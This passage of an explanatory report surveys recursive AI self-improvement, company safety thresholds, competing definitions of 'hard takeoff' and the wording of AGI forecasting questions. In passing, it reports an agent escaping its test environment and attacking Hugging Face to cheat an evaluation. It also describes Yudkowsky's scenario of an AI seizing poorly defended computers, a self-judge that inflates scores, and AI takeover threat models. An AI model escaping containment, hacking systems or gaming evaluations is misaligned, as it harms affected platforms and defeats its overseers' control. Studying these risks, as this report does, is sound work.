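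| Strict sense | The system and its way of improving itself | Possibly nobody |

The survey's most important distinction is between bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, and open-ended RSI, in which it has no such standard and also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers are about bounded self-refinement. Although the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, it is presumably bounded because the benchmark used to score it, SWE-bench, stays the same.

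The largest group, 393 papers, covers improvement during use, and 340 cover training on self-generated material. Another 318 are about evaluators, 139 about AI doing AI research, and 60 about theory, limits and safety. These proportions are rough because they depend partly on the choice of searches, and only one person checked the classification. The survey also can't include companies' private work, which is probably the most advanced.

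Training a model on its own output won't necessarily improve it. The survey found that the method works where something reliable can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and degrades where nothing can. A model that approves its own mistakes will learn them. In one experiment that the audit by Chen and colleagues mentions, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the model's accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same.

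A-Evolve-Training is probably the published system that comes closest to developing its own successor. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, it ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human intervention. It proposed changes to the data and methods, launched the training runs, and decided what to keep. Its final model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was rising without any gain on the outside measure, and it stopped relying on that score. But people had chosen the goal and the range of things it could try.

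Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that companies should build AI that does research together with people instead of AI that improves itself. They think this "co-improvement" is both safer and easier to achieve. By Willison's definition it would still be RSI, since the AI would be helping to train its successors.

### What Anthropic reports

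Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines RSI as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". This definition rules out human involvement but does not require acceleration. An AI could build a slightly better successor on its own, and that successor could build another with an even smaller improvement.

Anthropic says that AI hasn't reached this point. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, told Axios in May that an AI had a better than 60 percent chance of fully training its successor by the end of 2028. In the same article, Axios described the early signs of AI speeding up research at Anthropic as a process "known as recursive self-improvement". Readers could therefore take RSI to mean either something that had already begun or something that would probably begin within three years.

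Anthropic's main figures measure quite different things:

- **More than 80 percent** of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026 was Claude's. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits.
- **8 times** as much code per day was coming from the typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines, not their quality.
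- **4 times** as much output was the median estimate when Anthropic asked 130 research staff in March how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.
- **52 times** was the average speedup that Mythos Preview achieved on code for training a small model, compared with about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.
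- **64 percent** of the time, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the human researcher did, according to another Claude model that could see how the session ended.

The last figure measures research judgment, which Anthropic regards as the main thing its models still lack. But it comes from 129 moments that the company chose because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The 64 percent therefore doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, and the improvement from 51 to 64 percent in five months is better evidence.

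Anthropic also had Claude agents investigate whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, so this impressive research has not yet improved Claude.

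Anthropic treats RSI as both a danger and a selling point. In June 2026, according to Willison, it announced that its new Claude models would, without telling users, give less effective help with developing frontier language models, because recent models could speed up their own development. It withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers. In November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, its co-founder Tom Brown told investors about "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train an equally good model with less computing power. He expected Claude to find these entirely by itself as Anthropic approached RSI, which would make their number grow faster and faster.

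### What OpenAI and the smaller companies report

For OpenAI, RSI is more a matter of degree. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes machine intelligence "playing a larger and larger role in its own development process". Such a process has no clear starting point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already claimed in February 2026 that its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex helped to engineer itself, presumably meaning that early versions helped people finish the later one.

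OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is the automated researcher that Altman and Pachocki had planned for March 2028. Fortune (2026) described this researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. The two men had spoken of full autonomy, but the September post mentions a researcher that "can work under human supervision", which is a safer goal and may be easier to meet.

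OpenAI reports that its research staff use 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the figure amounts to about one agent per researcher, running around the clock. Eight hours spent on a failed approach count as much as eight hours spent on a successful one, so the figure doesn't show that agents do three times as much research as people.

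OpenAI published other figures that give this one context. High-level planning was a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. The company acknowledges that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these numbers.

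Sakana AI set up an RSI Lab in 2026 with a four-phase plan. In the third phase, which it calls recursive self-improvement, AI agents write, test and verify the code of their own underlying architectures. The lab's published results include first place in a programming contest with 804 human participants and a system that solved hard optimization problems with only 150 samples. These results show good problem-solving, but they don't show that either system became better at improving itself. Sakana AI acknowledges difficulties, including self-modifications that "pass benchmarks but fail in deployment".

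The startups also use the term in different senses. Richard Socher, chief executive of the search company You.com, told Axios that he was starting a company to automate the scientific method, and Bloomberg reported that it might be valued at about $4 billion. Clark notes in his newsletter that another startup, Noeri, works on models that keep learning after deployment.

### Why the differences matter

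Suppose an AI company's systems take 12 months to double in capability, on some agreed measure. What happens next depends on how long each later doubling takes compared with the one before.

If each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, the doublings take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on. The series sums to 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so any number of doublings fits within five years. If every doubling takes 12 months, growth is exponential, and capability increases 32-fold in the same five years. If each takes 1.2 times as long as the last, progress slows, and the company doesn't quite complete four doublings in that time.

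| Each doubling compared with the last | Capability after 2 years | Time needed for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as long | 5 times the starting level | About 4½ years |
| Equally long | 4 times | 10 years |
| 1.2 times as long | 3.6 times | About 26 years |

After two years the three cases are still so close that ordinary errors in measuring capability could hide the difference, but later they are very far apart. The fastest case can't continue forever, because the 31st doubling would take about eleven hours, too little time to train and test a new model.

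AI could be getting better at AI research in all three cases. What matters is whether it improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R = χa / σ

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after review, testing and training, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *a* is 0.5, χ is 0.6 and σ is 0.25, then R is 1.2, and the effect of each small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. If human reviewers can't keep up and χ falls to 0.4, R falls to 0.8 and the effect fades. Other things being equal, each doubling takes less time than the last when R is above 1, and more time when R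 is below 1.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose that each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last without AI, and that programming takes up 30 percent of the time. After the first doubling, AI takes over all the programming and does it instantly. The first four doublings then take 12, 10.1, 12.1 and 14.5 months. The company can only eliminate its programming time once, so the faster second doubling isn't the start of an explosion, though it looks like one. After that, each doubling again takes 1.2 times as long as the last, even though AI writes all the code.

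Anthropic has noticed part of this problem, because human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code. It still argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, the evidence implies "compounding acceleration". That claim is too strong, because the evidence implies only that Anthropic works faster than before. For the gain to compound, each new model has to remove some of the remaining delay. Claude's rising success rates suggest that this has been happening so far, and they support Anthropic's argument better than the 80 percent figure does.

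Faster progress alone doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic cites measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, showing that the length of task models can complete now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. The 0.8 case predicts shorter doubling times. But more money and computing power could also have shortened them, and Burtsev shows that such resources can speed up progress without changing R. In his model, R can also exceed 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. And if companies learn from each other's discoveries, R can be above 1 for the industry but below 1 inside every company, so no company's internal figures would reveal it.

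Computing power may be the hardest limit to get around. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu used data on four AI companies to try to estimate whether extra research labor can make up for a shortage of computing power. In one version of their model, it can, so automated researchers could keep speeding up progress on existing machines. In the other version, which accounts for how large the leading experiments have become, it can't, and a million automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computers.

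### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

The major AI companies have published policies that tie certain AI capabilities to safety measures. AI research is one of these capabilities, so the companies had to decide what level of automation should count as dangerous.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had previously treated self-improvement as part of a wider category, "Model Autonomy", which also covered an AI's ability to act for long periods without direction and to copy itself. In April 2025 it separated self-improvement from these abilities because it considered a hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities a danger of its own. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May of that year that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

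A model reaches the lower threshold, "High", when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security controls. The post about the research intern doesn't say whether the intern meets this threshold. OpenAI's definition of the intern includes tasks that take a skilled researcher days, although an intern sounds less capable than a mid-career engineer.

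The upper threshold, "Critical", is a model that is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this:

- The model is a superhuman research scientist.
- It brings about a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months.

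Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

A steady fivefold speedup isn't recursive in Yudkowsky's sense. In the doubling example, it would shorten all the doublings equally and leave the ratio between them unchanged. OpenAI's substitute measure is still defensible, because a fivefold speedup could overwhelm a company's safety staff even if it never became sixfold. The delay is a more serious problem, because at the pace in OpenAI's own example, a generation every four weeks, about three new generations could arrive in the first three months, before anyone could be sure that the pace was sustained.

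The superhuman research scientist is meant to give an earlier warning, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI hasn't defined the term. Models are already superhuman at narrow research tasks, as Anthropic's speedup test shows. The critique also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the published safety report for GPT-5.5, and argues that independent bodies should decide when a model crosses the line. Outsiders would need extensive access to judge how fast OpenAI's research is going, but OpenAI's strong interest in not having to stop is a reason to grant it.

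Anthropic has revised its thresholds more often. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress (Anthropic, 2026). If a model reached the lower level, called AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explained how it had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

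Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. Its new threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities and said this didn't significantly change the policy, but the two readings can give different answers. In March its research staff had estimated that they were four times as productive as they would be without AI, so on the productivity reading Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. The capability reading makes more sense, because the danger comes from what the models can do, but it is harder to apply. METR's doubling time fell from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold acceleration on one measure, and nobody knows how much of that AI caused.

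The rewrite also changed what a threshold does. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the original policy matched capability levels with required safeguards. The new one relies more on published safety goals and on Risk Reports about Anthropic's models, and this structure remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in July. Anthropic says it is free to pause development whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy doesn't require it. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. That is true, but being free to pause is a weaker commitment than being required to.

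Google DeepMind has also revised its thresholds. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of a dangerous speedup. In February 2025 the company changed the example to overall AI progress at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. A separate threshold covers AI that can fully automate, at a comparable cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms. Reaching either threshold mainly calls for tighter security to prevent theft of the model.

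## Hard takeoff and the several meanings of "fast"

Once AI can do most of the work of improving itself, people might have days or decades to respond to what follows. Writers on AI call a quick transition a fast or hard takeoff, but they measure speed differently, so a two-year transition can count as slow, moderate or fast depending on the definition.

### One system or the whole economy

The best-known meaning of "hard takeoff" comes from a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. They debated on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, and MIRI published the debate as a book in 2013, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom", which imitates the sound of something suddenly expanding, became a synonym for hard takeoff.

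Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, started from the difference between collecting interest and reinvesting it. If researchers of constant ability improve a machine, its ability *y* might grow steadily, as y = mt. If the machine does the improving, its rate of improvement depends on its own ability, so dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(mt), though he didn't take this equation literally. He claimed that an AI working on itself would either run out of useful improvements or improve explosively. A smooth rise at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he thought it unlikely that AI would pass through this "soft takeoff keyhole".

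He also described ways an AI's ability could jump without any change in its design. A slowly improving AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet and gain 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that made it only 10 times better at improving itself, the gain might be enough to cause the jump, just as piling up more uranium can start a chain reaction. He expected the real explosion to come once an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite a textbook on it.

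Yudkowsky predicted "AI go FOOM" but gave no timetable. One reader objected that someone who can't predict quantities can't rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that you can be unsure where an asteroid will go and still estimate the size of the gap it would have to pass through. That is a good answer if the gap is small, but another reader pointed out that *m* can take any value. At 3 percent a year, the same equation describes ordinary economic growth. In the earlier example, where each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, the explosion lasts five years without any fine-tuning because the first doubling takes a year.

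Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months, but he doubted that one project would pull far ahead of everyone else. If output doubled every few months while thousands of firms shared the gains, he would have won the debate even though the change was fast.

### Bostrom's clock

In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to a strong form of superintelligence, "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives his three categories:

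- A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries.
- A moderate one takes months or years.
- A fast one takes minutes to days.

The scale has no category for a takeoff of a few weeks. It classifies takeoffs by duration because duration determines how much people can do in response. Over decades, governments can set up new institutions and researchers can test each system before building the next, but in a few hours they can do almost nothing.

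The forecaster Ajeya Cotra objects that both ends of the interval are "very slippery". Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a mild version of it, which makes their takeoff seem longer. Two people can expect the same machines on the same dates, with superintelligence in 2030, and still disagree about the length of the takeoff. One who agrees with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that AGI had arrived by 2023 believes in a seven-year takeoff, while one who would first apply the term AGI to the machines of 2029 believes in a one-year takeoff.

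*Redefining Fast Takeoff* objects instead that calendar time may not show how much people can get done. If the first human-level AI consisted of simulated people who kept their human values and ran very fast, they might do years of safety research in a few days. The essay therefore proposes measuring how much useful alignment work people can do before superintelligence arrives. This measure is closer to Bostrom's own concern, but nobody knows how much work is enough or has a good way to count it. Counting safety papers, one of the essay's admittedly rough suggestions, would reward people for publishing more papers.

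### Christiano's economic test

In 2018, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed a test of takeoff speed that doesn't require a definition of human-level AI. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast.

"Slow" is a strange word for doubling world output in four years, which takes growth of 19 percent a year. Output now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a somewhat worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so it should come first and already have large effects.

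When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in 2021, Yudkowsky attacked the second half of that argument. He said chimpanzees have perhaps 95 percent of the human brain's design but nowhere near 10 percent of our effect on the world. Christiano had already answered that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies try to make every AI useful. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are useless because they aren't general, and that human generality evolved through a fairly small change, so AI developers might reach it the same way. Language models have since shown that AI can be broad and commercially useful well before it matches the best people, which favors Christiano. But Yudkowsky already considered that breadth shallow in 2021, and he could say that a deeper kind is still to come.

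He also objected that economic output is the wrong thing to watch. Even if an AI designs a vaccine in an hour, regulators still need months, so AI could become very powerful without moving the economic statistics. He mainly expected the economy to keep growing by about 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises a milder version of this worry. It argues that AI could improve steadily for years while still too small a part of the economy to matter. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI can replace human work perfectly and human output stays fixed at 1.

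- If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, because the total goes from 2 to 4. Four years before that, AI output was 1/81. The total therefore almost doubled in the preceding four years, from 1.01 to 2, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. The takeoff is slow.
- If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when it goes from 0.5 to 2 and the total goes from 1.5 to 3. In the four years before that, the total grew by only about half. The takeoff is fast.

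So two forecasters can be on opposite sides of the line because one expects AI output to triple each year and the other expects it to quadruple. Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, but said almost all of it was for cases close to the line.

Cotra prefers to measure physical technology. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers the prospect of a century of progress in a decade, which would average ten years of progress per calendar year. On the classic fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks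 or days. On the slow view, the world takes years to become unrecognizable, because robots and factories have to become part of the feedback loop. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect no takeoff at all, even if they think AGI is close.

### Sudden and gradual

Many arguments about "fast" takeoff concern continuity, meaning whether AI's abilities or effects jump far above their earlier trend. Continuity is separate from duration. A takeoff could be short but continuous, with AI rising smoothly from human level to superintelligence in a week, or long but discontinuous, with AI staying at human level for ten years and then leaping ahead overnight.

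Whether progress looks continuous also depends on what you measure. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, at the University of Chicago. The pile was built up gradually and was almost critical an hour earlier, but at that point it produced hardly any power. An AI's design might likewise improve gradually while its effect on the world jumps.

Because "slow" suggests a long wait, some researchers want to replace "slow" and "fast" with "gradual" and "sudden". In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or a return to "soft" and "hard". Raemon had long assumed that "slow takeoff" meant one that took more calendar time, and expects policymakers to make the same mistake.

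The mistake matters because a gradual takeoff can bring powerful AI sooner. Suppose building it takes another 20 years of research at today's pace. If AI doesn't help with the research until the very end, powerful AI arrives after 20 years. If moderately capable AI doubles the pace after 10 years, the remaining work takes 5 years instead of 10, and powerful AI arrives after 15. Useful early systems would probably also attract more money, which would shorten the wait further. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows slow and fast takeoff on the same graph, and the "slow" curve is higher at every point.

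Yudkowsky called it "disingenuous" to say that a slower takeoff means an earlier impact, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later than he does. Both sides can be right, because the example holds the difficulty of the problem fixed at 20 years of work, while someone who thinks AI improves gradually may also think the problem is harder, perhaps 40 years of work. If the pace still doubled after 10 years, powerful AI would then take 25 years.

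"Sudden" and "gradual" describe the shape of a takeoff better than "fast" and "slow", but they leave out its length. "Gradual" could mislead a minister into thinking there is plenty of time, since a gradual takeoff can still be over within the minister's term.

### Two years on every scale

In one hypothetical scenario, world output starts at $100 trillion and doubles to $200 trillion over four years. In the fifth year it doubles again, to $400 trillion. Human-level AI arrives at the start of the fourth year, and strong superintelligence at the end of the fifth.

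| Measure | What decides the matter | Verdict on these events |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Hanson | Whether one system leaves the rest of the world behind | Not settled by the figures |
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to strong superintelligence | Moderate, at two years |
| Christiano | Whether a four-year doubling of output comes before a one-year doubling | Slow |
| Continuity | Whether there is a jump above the earlier trend | Gradual if growth picked up smoothly |
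| Cotra | Years of technological progress per calendar year | Needs figures for technology |
| Much current speech | Whether change seems very quick | Fast |

Tom Davidson's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. AI that can do every cognitive task is at about human level, so Davidson's takeoff ends roughly when Bostrom's begins. In the example, Davidson's takeoff would be over by about the start of the fourth year.

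LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* treats "soft" as a synonym for "slow" and describes a soft takeoff as one in which an AGI improves itself over years or decades. By that definition, the two-year example is soft, although Bostrom put "years" in his moderate category. By contrast, ronbodkin (2026) responds in *AI Takeoff* to arguments for "rapid takeoff" with a model of one that lasts more than a year, and writes that it "just takes" that long. People who use "rapid" this way would readily call the two-year example fast.

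### "The takeoff has started"

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive opened *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). He also wrote that progress was "one smooth curve", that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable", and that people would still swim in lakes in the 2030s. He thought the pace could change greatly if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month, but he used "takeoff" to mean a process that had already begun and still felt fairly normal.

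Altman called AI's help with research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code without people. Fortune (2025) dropped this distinction when it explained his "event horizon" as the point "at which AI begins to improve itself". That explanation also gave the metaphor a new meaning, because in older writing about the singularity the event horizon was the point beyond which nobody could predict the future. Altman, however, followed his use of the metaphor with year-by-year predictions.

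Elon Musk went further in March 2026, in the Moonshots with Peter Diamandis episode *Elon Musk* (2026). The host asked whether he expected a hard takeoff once AI could improve itself without people. Musk answered, "We're in the hard takeoff," and added, "Right now." His evidence was that he kept waking up to new breakthroughs. The summary published with the transcript listed a hard takeoff "already underway" among the episode's trends.

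Musk had just said that self-improvement was "not yet fully automated". Yudkowsky expected the explosion only once the AI could do AI theory itself, so Musk's hard takeoff began before Yudkowsky's could have. Musk also predicted that the economy would grow at least tenfold in ten years. If it grew tenfold at a steady rate, output would double about every three years. It would therefore double within four years without ever doubling within one, so this takeoff would not count as fast under Christiano's test.

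Four months later the programmer George Hotz wrote that there was "still no hard takeoff". In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he argues that software can't speed up the physical world much. A cheap shipment from China spends three weeks on a boat, and a chip takes three months to make. Musk's and Hotz's statements about 2026 are compatible, because Musk was talking about software and Hotz about physical things. Musk could accept Hotz's points about shipping and manufacturing times, and Hotz could accept that AI models were improving overnight. They do disagree about the future, since Musk expects machinery on the Moon within ten years that launches cargo into space.

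In July 2026 Altman and Musk both said that the singularity had begun, but Altman was describing a manageable period and Musk an unpredictable one. That month an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and that Musk wrote nearly the same on X. Altman's singularity is a gentle one in which "wonders become routine". Musk had told Diamandis that the singularity has its name "for a reason", because it is hard to know what happens inside it.

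Their critics used still other standards. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The OpenAI agent was still trying to complete a task people had given it, and the company could shut it down. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, pointed to employers who had hoped AI would do people's work but were hiring again. That is fair evidence against Musk's age of abundance, but not against Altman's claim, because he never said the change would already be visible in most workplaces.

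Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano, the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within a year. Expecting rapid progress might not mean he has changed his view, since progress can be extremely quick and still count as slow by his test. But a takeover within a year would not be a slow takeoff even by his own definition, because world output would have no time to complete a four-year doubling first.

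### Whether the loose sense is good enough

It is reasonable to use "hard takeoff" for any very rapid progress, because Bostrom's scale was about whether people would have time to react, and most listeners want to know that too. If a parliament needs three years to pass a law and AI goes from human level to superintelligence in two, the law comes too late whether or not Christiano's test counts the takeoff as slow. Mowshowitz similarly argues that recursive self-improvement has no exact starting time, but that it is still useful to speak of a point when it has "clearly begun in earnest".

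The defense works best for a listener who only has to decide whether to hurry, because someone deciding what to do needs to know which kind of fast takeoff the speaker expects. If change is gradual, danger should become visible before it becomes extreme, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists what that would allow, such as testing systems slightly below the human level and getting governments involved. MIRI's conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism concludes that people who expect a gradual takeoff should put more effort into governance, while those who expect a sudden one should work on the hardest technical problems now. The Yudkowsky–Hanson question also affects what a government should watch. If a single system is likely to pull ahead, the government should watch the few companies that could build it, but if the whole economy speeds up together, watching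 those companies will miss most of what happens.

Having time to react also helps less if people don't use it. Christiano predicted that everyone would probably be "freaking out" before incredibly powerful AI appeared. Yudkowsky responded with the example of Covid. It arrived in fairly predictable waves, but regulators kept to their usual pace, and rich countries stopped rushing to build vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. A two-year takeoff would give governments less time than the pandemic did, though his example doesn't show that they would ignore AI.

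## How forecasting questions about AGI are worded and settled

How long governments have to prepare for AGI depends partly on when it arrives, and people who want a date often take one from a forecasting site. On December 6, 2026, the forecast for Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 15, 2030. That is the forecast date for the event described in the question's resolution criteria. Depending on the AGI question, that event can be a robot building a model Ferrari or a company using the term "AGI" in a press release.

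### From a question to an answer

A forecasting question has a headline and resolution criteria, which state what has to happen, by when, and who or what will confirm it. On Metaculus, forecasters spread their probability over the possible dates and the site combines their answers. The published date is a median, so the forecasters as a group think the event is as likely to come before it as after it.

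Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets where people trade with real money. A "Yes" share pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 14 cents implies a chance of about 14 percent. Manifold works similarly but uses play money.

To settle a question, someone has to compare its criteria with what happened. On Metaculus an administrator does this, and on Manifold it is usually whoever wrote the question. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA decide the outcome when the published source is ambiguous, according to Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* A question can close without an answer if its criteria no longer fit the world at all.

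### "Weakly general AI"

The older of the two long-running Metaculus questions opened on January 18, 2020. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for a single unified software system that could do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
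2. Score at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader needs common sense to know what "it" refers to.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The system may see only images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
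4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

By February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick thought the game was the only test AI had yet to pass. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

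The tally is a bit generous. GPT-3's developers reported just under 90 percent on the original Winograd set and 78 percent on a harder one, so credit for the Winograd test should probably go to a later model. GPT-4 did well enough at mathematics, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many SAT exams it trained on, so outsiders can't check whether it stayed within the limit of ten. An administrator who required proof of this might never get it for any commercial model.

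The Turing test is harder to judge, because nobody has held the Loebner contest since 2019. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), depended on an actual medal. Its five forecasters gave a median date of July 2031, and it closed in March 2025 as "Ambiguous". Anthony's wording, "of the type that would win", avoids this problem by allowing an equivalent test, but somebody has to decide which tests are equivalent.

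In the study behind Mollick's claim, people picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time after five-minute conversations. Metaculus's administrators had interpreted the Loebner standard as an adversarial test, partly because the contest's judges used to test the chatbots with Winograd schemas. An informed judge can easily catch a commercial model by asking how to make a chemical weapon. Most people would say they have no idea, while the model would say it can't help with that. To pass, a company might have to build a version that is willing to pretend to be human, which it has little reason to do. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Loebner criterion would be the hardest of the four to meet because it is the only one with an opponent. On Mollick's count, it was met before the criterion based on a 1984 video game, but on a strict reading it may still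 be unmet.

Mollick also drew on three different models, and the question requires one. The phrase "single unified" mattered a great deal in 2020 because each test had its own specialist programs. Uber's Go-Explore, for example, had already beaten Montezuma's Revenge, though with far more than 100 hours of practice. Without that phrase, a developer could have put four such programs behind one menu and called the result general. According to the explanation of "unified" that Matuschak copied into his notes, the system should be able to do things like explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, a requirement meant to exclude anything "cobbled together" from specialized parts.

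Current language models can do the first three tasks on their own, or nearly, so the phrase now matters mainly for the game. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's score depended on the software around it, suggests that reasonable people would disagree about whether a chatbot connected to a separate game-playing program counts as one system.

### The harder list

The second question is about "general AI" without the "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria in full. Again a single unified system has to do everything:

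1. Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can also send images and audio files, and the judges ask difficult questions chosen to favor the humans.
2. Given a suitable robot body and human-readable instructions, assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a racing car, or something equivalent.
3. Score at least 75 percent in every subject, and 90 percent on average, on a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, usually known as MMLU.
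4. Solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only its first answer to each.

The human standard is different too. A typical graduate could easily do everything on the first list, whereas tasks on the second only have to be "completable by at least some humans". Probably nobody could do all of them, since the dataset runs from law to virology. The second definition raises the bar, but openly, because both definitions are on the same site.

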